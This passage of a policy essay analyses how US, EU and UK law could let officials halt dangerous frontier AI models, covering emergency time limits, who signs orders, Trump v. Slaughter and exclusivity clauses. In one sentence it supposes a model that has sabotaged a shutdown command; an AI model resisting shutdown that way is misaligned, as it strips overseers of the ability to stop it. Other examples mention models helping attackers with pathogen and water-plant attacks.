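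The secretary would still choose the target, which is the power that is easiest to abuse. A general emergency also has no obvious end, because there will always be some dangerous model somewhere, whereas an emergency over a faulty filter can end once the company repairs it. Presidents can also use an emergency that stays in force for new purposes. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* criticizes Biden for relying on Trump's COVID-19 emergency to claim the power to forgive student loans. The Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2023, after millions of people had applied.

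Having Congress confirm individual orders seems safer, provided it does not have to vote on all of them. A judge can review an order that blocks three accounts or disables one function. Congress could vote only on orders that take a model away from every customer for more than, say, 60 days. Very few orders would last that long if companies repaired their models promptly; Anthropic got its own back online in 18 days.

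### When the danger outlasts the order

A rule that ends an order if Congress does not act can also lift the halt on a dangerous model. Members may disagree about the evidence, or prefer not to vote because they would share the blame for any mistake. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution for this kind of rigidity. It allows an emergency of 90 days and a single extension of 60, after which the emergency ends whatever is happening in the country. He calls the resulting gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness".

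American export controls show how officials may respond when a law expires. Congress let the main export-control law lapse in August 2001, although hardly anybody wanted the controls to end. President Bush kept them in force by declaring a national emergency, which presidents could renew without Congress. The controls rested on that emergency until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, the same law that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026. The president renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025, according to the Brennan Center for Justice.

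No single default suits every shutdown, because the harm from a mistaken lapse depends on the danger. If a shutdown cost 50 million dollars a day, an invented figure, another 90 days would cost 4.5 billion. That is more than the harm from a billion-dollar cyberattack, even if the attack were certain, so the shutdown should lapse and milder measures should replace it. If the danger is an epidemic that would do 100 billion dollars of harm, the shutdown is worth continuing when the chance of the epidemic exceeds 4.5 per cent.

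One solution is to weaken the order at the deadline instead of ending it. If Congress did not vote, the company could bring its model back but would have to keep the dangerous function disabled. A filter that imposes little burden can be worth keeping even when an attack is unlikely. This would not work in every case, because in the example where attackers extracted a process for making airborne rabies, only full withdrawal was enough. For such cases, a judge could extend the shutdown for 30 days at a time if the government presented new tests and strong evidence that nothing milder would work.

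A restriction on publishing the model's weights should last longest. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after an order lapses, officials can halt it again, but they cannot recall published weights. Keeping the weights private has very little effect on customers of a hosted service. It would do much more harm to a developer whose business depends on open publication, so that developer should still be able to ask a judge to lift the restriction.

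## Who should hold the power, and what if they refuse to use it?

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the homeland security secretary. The president can fire either secretary at will, so a president who wanted to punish or protect a developer could largely control how the secretary used the power. Congress could spread the decision among more people, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court removed the main legal protection for officials who defy a president.

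### One signature or two

A single secretary can decide within minutes, and the public knows whom to blame. But the Commerce Department also promotes American exports, so its secretary has a reason to keep a successful American model on sale. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, she would also appoint the under secretary for AI security, the only official she has to consult before issuing an order.

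Congress could require two officials to agree, or let either act alone. Let *a* be the chance that an official signs a wrongful order and *b* the chance that she refuses a necessary one. If the two make their mistakes independently, requiring both signatures cuts the chance of a wrongful order to *a*² but raises the chance of a necessary order being blocked to 1 − (1 − *b*)². With invented values of 20 per cent for *a* and 10 per cent for *b*, those chances are 4 per cent and 19 per cent. If either official could act alone, they would be 36 per cent and 1 per cent.

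| Rule | Wrongful order goes ahead | Necessary order is missed |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Either may act | 36% | 1% |

Whether one or both officials should have to sign depends on what the order does. Wrongly filtering one function does little harm, so either official could be allowed to impose a filter alone for a few days. A full shutdown is disruptive enough to justify requiring both signatures.

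Two cabinet members who must both sign an order may not judge it independently. If they want to keep their jobs, they will tend to make the same mistakes when the president tells them what he wants. Requiring a second signature still makes a bad order harder to keep quiet. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The third official in line fired the prosecutor that same evening. The refusals delayed the firing by only a few hours, but the public reaction helped to start the impeachment inquiry against Nixon.

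### A commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress would probably have chosen an independent commission, with members from both parties whom the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. Some AI proposals have also involved a new agency. A 2024 model bill, covered in Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, would have set up a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and included emergency powers. In its June framework, Anthropic leaves the "Agency" unnamed and asks for structural safeguards against too much discretion.

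On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to fire anyone who uses it.

Under the Supreme Court's test, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An order to stop running a model would plainly meet that test, so Congress almost certainly could not protect the members of a commission with a halt power from being fired by the president without cause.

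The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, in which the Court found that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI regulator would gain little under either reading, because it would have no comparable history.

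Congress can still set a commission's voting rules. Suppose the commission has five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes for a shutdown. A president who wanted to punish a company would then need at least one vote from the other party. But he could fire both of that party's members and leave their seats empty. The remaining three could not order any shutdown, whether wrongful or necessary.

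When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost the quorum it needed to decide cases and went without one for most of the year. A president who wanted to protect a favoured developer could disable an AI commission in the same way. The Congressional Research Service warns that such voting rules can leave an agency unable to act "quickly, or at all".

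Commissions can act quickly if they plan for it. Federal law normally requires a week's public notice of their meetings, but members can vote to meet sooner. The SEC also lets one commissioner act alone on urgent business and report to the others afterwards. An AI commission could let a duty officer impose short, narrow restrictions. The officer could still do so if a president emptied some of the commission's seats.

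*Slaughter* did not decide whether the president can directly fire "inferior officers", who work under a department head, so Congress may still be able to protect them from removal. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would probably be one, since the secretary appoints her. Congress could require her agreement for every order and let the secretary remove her only for good cause. Older decisions allowed some protection of this kind, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called them into question.

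If Congress guessed wrong, a halted company could use the mistake to get into court early. The FRONTIER Act's bar on early review does not cover claims that the secretary's structure or authority is unconstitutional. A developer could argue that an unlawfully protected official had taken part in the decision, and the court could hear that claim without examining the evidence about the developer's model.

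Federal judges are now almost the only officials Congress can entrust with such a decision whom the president cannot fire. This strengthens the case for early court review. A commission would still provide expertise and a record of dissenting votes that a judge could use, but it would lack the independence from the president that commissions used to have.

### The European Commission

The European Union has given its power to officials whom no national leader can dismiss. The European Commission has 27 members, one from each country. The Commission's president can require a member to resign, and the European Parliament can force out all 27 by a two-thirds vote.

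Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Staff in its AI Office handle most of the enforcement. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model, with access to its source code if necessary.

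Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer reduce the risk from a model, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with 50 billion dollars in revenue, the maximum fine would be 1.5 billion dollars.

Article 93's test is much looser than the FRONTIER Act's. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the danger to be imminent. The Commission has to find the measure "necessary and appropriate", and it can order a reduction in a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has also raised a serious and substantiated concern. The panel is a better source of warnings than the IVOs, because the Commission chooses the experts and they must be independent of the developers. But the Commission can act without an alert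 from the panel, and it can ignore one.

The company's rights come from a 2019 regulation on product safety, which Article 94 applies to these models. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction.

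No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 appears to have become public in the first months. The Commission may still have pressed developers to make changes, because it can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company and make the company's promises binding instead of ordering one of these measures. A developer could change its model during these talks without the public learning how serious the threat of a recall had been.

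In an emergency, the Commission could legally act within days. A disputed case would probably take months, since officials would ask for documents, run their own evaluation and hear the company, and the Act sets no overall deadline. The company would then have two months to sue in the General Court in Luxembourg. The restriction would stay in force unless the court's president suspended it. To get a suspension, the company would have to show that it urgently needs one to avoid serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue is usually not enough.

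A full judgment often takes more than a year and may then be appealed. The Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the litigation ended only in September 2024. That was a competition case with an enormous file, but even a quarter of that time would be longer than the commercial life of most frontier models.

The European power also has gaps. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it covers internal use less clearly than the FRONTIER Act does. The Commission probably could not have stopped the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act would have applied more clearly to Anthropic's June release, because Fable 5 was on general sale.

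Only the Commission can enforce these rules against the developers of general-purpose models. A national authority that sees a danger can ask it to act. If the Commission refuses, its critics can sue under EU law for failure to act, but they must first call on it to act and then wait two months, which is too slow to help against a danger that unfolds in days. A private party must also show that the missing decision would have concerned it directly.

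National authorities still have their powers under other laws. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. The authority acted on privacy grounds, but the case shows that a second regulator can stop a service quickly when the first cannot or will not.

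### British ministers

No British law gives ministers a power designed to halt an AI model. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement and cannot order a halt. In a grave emergency, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act.

Several other laws come close to granting this power. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content or protecting children. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo takeovers and purchases of sensitive technology, possibly including model weights. Neither would help with the water-plant example, where the model is legal, nobody has bought anything, and the danger is the model's ability to write attack code.

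The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would be a more natural place for a halt power. In its original form, it extends security rules to large data centres and lets ministers direct regulated companies when a threat to the companies' systems endangers national security. Ministers might use this power to make a data centre cut off a model that was attacking its network, but they would struggle to use it against a model that was teaching someone to grow a virus, because the data centre's own systems would not be under threat.

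An amendment that added a real power to halt frontier AI would therefore have to cover developers as well as data centres, and harms unrelated to network security. It would also need its own time limit and court procedure. Otherwise, ministers would gain a stronger power subject only to the existing checks.

Geography limits what any British power could do. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. A British order could make them stop serving British customers and could switch off computers in Britain, but it could not stop a model running in Texas unless the company chose to obey.

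### When the official does nothing

An official might leave a dangerous model running because she is friends with the company's founder, opposes regulation, or fears that a halt would help China. After Amodei and others called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump dismissed them as "negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. His administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders meant to sustain an AI boom, which technology leaders say is driving the economy.

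This is a legitimate general approach to policy. The losses from a halt are certain, while the harm it might prevent is a forecast, and customers who lose an American model may switch to a foreign one. But a belief in moving fast is a poor reason not to act on evidence that a particular model is about to help somebody poison a city's water. It also doesn't protect every company from a halt, since the same administration took Anthropic's models offline in June. A law has to account for a president who is reluctant to stop AI in general but willing to stop a company he dislikes.

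The FRONTIER Act would do little about a secretary who refuses to act. She "may" issue an order but never has to. She has a deadline for answering a company that wants an order lifted, but section 8 sets no deadline for answering an IVO that has referred a dangerous model. Her reports to Congress do not have to mention orders she decided not to issue.

If an agency refused to use its emergency power, courts would not normally force it to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the use of drugs in lethal injections that were not approved for that purpose, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. To overcome that presumption, Congress has to specify when the agency must act.

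### A duty to answer

The simplest remedy is to make the secretary decide. A law could give her 72 hours after a referral to issue an order, negotiate a fix or refuse in writing. If she refused, she would publish her reasons, leaving out any detail that would teach people how to misuse the model, and send the full version to the congressional committees.

The law should also limit the reasons an official can give for refusing to act. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it thought regulation might weaken the president's position in climate talks with other countries. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the agency had to base its refusal on the terms of the Clean Air Act. Under a similar rule, a commerce secretary could refuse because the test was unreliable or a filter had removed the danger,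 but not because a rival country was catching up, unless Congress had permitted that reason.

Massachusetts won its case almost four years after the EPA's refusal, so lawsuits are too slow to rely on against a fast-moving danger. The deadline works mainly because a named official has to sign any refusal, knowing that investigators will read it if people die.

That pressure can also lead to more wrongful halts, because an official who must sign something may order a shutdown to protect herself. She would be less tempted if she could impose a narrow measure while further tests run, since she could then respond to a referral without closing the whole service.

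### Letting someone else go to court

The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which Anthropic's Anthony Cimino cites as a model for urgent court orders, gives workers a remedy if the government refuses to seek one. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must tell the workers that he is recommending court action. If the labor secretary then arbitrarily fails to seek an order, a worker who might be hurt can ask a federal judge to compel her to do so. The published accounts of Anthropic's draft describe no similar right.

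Unlike the worker in that law, an AI evaluator usually has no personal stake in the outcome. Federal courts can hear suits only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or face one soon. An IVO that finds a dangerous model is not itself in danger. It also depends on developers for its income, so it might be reluctant to sue even if it could.

Congress also could not let an evaluator sue on the government's behalf, because the *Slaughter* majority counted bringing cases in the name of the United States as executive power, which the president must be able to control. The evaluator, or someone else, would have to sue in their own name to make the secretary do her duty. A water utility whose control software the model can attack would be in a stronger position to sue than the evaluator who discovered the attack.

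States could be even better placed to sue. In the climate case, the Supreme Court gave Massachusetts some extra latitude to sue because it is a state. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), it refused to let two states challenge a federal policy of arresting fewer immigrants, and suggested that a law expressly authorising such suits might have changed the analysis. An AI law should therefore expressly authorise states to sue.

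The FRONTIER Act would already let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals, so they would know of the danger even if Washington refused to act. Congress could also let a state attorney general ask the federal court in Washington for a seven-day restriction if an IVO has referred a model and the secretary has refused to act or missed her deadline. Requiring the referral would stop an ambitious attorney general from using the procedure to attack an unpopular company without evidence.

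Eight states are already trying a much broader route by suing OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz. They want a court to forbid any further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, and to block models that can improve themselves until the company can ensure that those models will share human values. A judge may well find these demands too sweeping or too vague to enforce. But if the federal government will not act, this kind of lawsuit may be the only way to get a decision from someone the president cannot fire.

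### What the exclusivity clauses would close

An exclusivity clause stops officials from picking an older law with fewer checks, but it may also leave others unable to step in if the one official with the power won't use it.

The FRONTIER Act's clause covers an action if its purpose or effect is to suspend, restrict, condition or otherwise limit a developer's work on a frontier model, and if officials take the action wholly or substantially because they see an imminent catastrophic risk. Every federal department and official, "including the President", would then have to use section 8. No other law could authorise the action unless that law expressly mentioned the section.

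On that ground, the clause would displace the export letters, IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and the Communications Act. Section 8 would be the only procedure left, and only the commerce secretary can use it. If she refused, the homeland security secretary could not step in, and the president would have to persuade or replace her because he could not issue the order himself.

The government could still use the same laws on other grounds. Commerce could send an export letter to keep a model from foreign spies, and the Pentagon could drop a supplier it distrusts. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act without mentioning section 8, the homeland security secretary could probably still act against a model that had sabotaged a shutdown command but threatened no mass harm.

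This gives officials a perverse incentive to hide their real reasons. Suppose a defence official believes that a model is about to help terrorists, and Commerce refuses to act. If he gives that reason, his order is unlawful. If he cites espionage instead, the order might survive, unless the company can prove that officials secretly believed its model was about to cause a catastrophe.

That would be harder to prove if officials stayed silent, as the Cato Institute criticised them for doing in June. Congress could require officials to state their grounds for any action that takes a frontier model away from most of its users, and presume that section 8 applies unless they prove otherwise.

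The clause usefully makes an order that evades section 8 unenforceable and lets the company sue at once. The company would therefore reach a judge sooner than one under a provisional order.

As CNA reports it, Anthropic's AEGIS draft would bar any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model, whatever the reason. It might therefore block an order from Homeland Security that the FRONTIER Act would allow. The reported wording does not name the president, and courts are reluctant to assume that a general reference to officials includes him.

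Cimino says the draft leaves export controls and "other national security authorities" in place, which makes it harder to interpret. That could be consistent with the bar on suspending a model if export rules only limit who may use it. In June, however, a limit on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown within an evening.

| Action | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Export letter citing imminent mass harm | Barred | Apparently allowed |
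| Export letter citing foreign espionage | Allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Homeland Security suspends a model over imminent mass harm | Barred | Barred |
| Homeland Security suspends a model on another ground | Allowed, if another law supports it | Apparently barred |
| State halts a model over catastrophic risk | Probably allowed | Barred |

The last row shows the largest difference. Under the FRONTIER Act, California's proposed shutdown authority and the eight states' lawsuit could both serve as backups. Hashim reports that the AEGIS draft is written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Cimino has since promised to clarify that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut down its models. That would let a state require developers to have a working shutdown switch, but not order them to use it.

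Congress could avoid much of this conflict by requiring a single procedure rather than giving a single official sole authority. If the first official refused or missed a deadline, a second person could act, but under the same evidence standard, time limits and judge. An administration could then no longer avoid the checks by using a looser statute, and one secretary could not block every halt. A backup from within the cabinet would be of little use against a president who opposes halts altogether, so closing the state route, as the AEGIS draft would, is riskier than closing the other federal routes.
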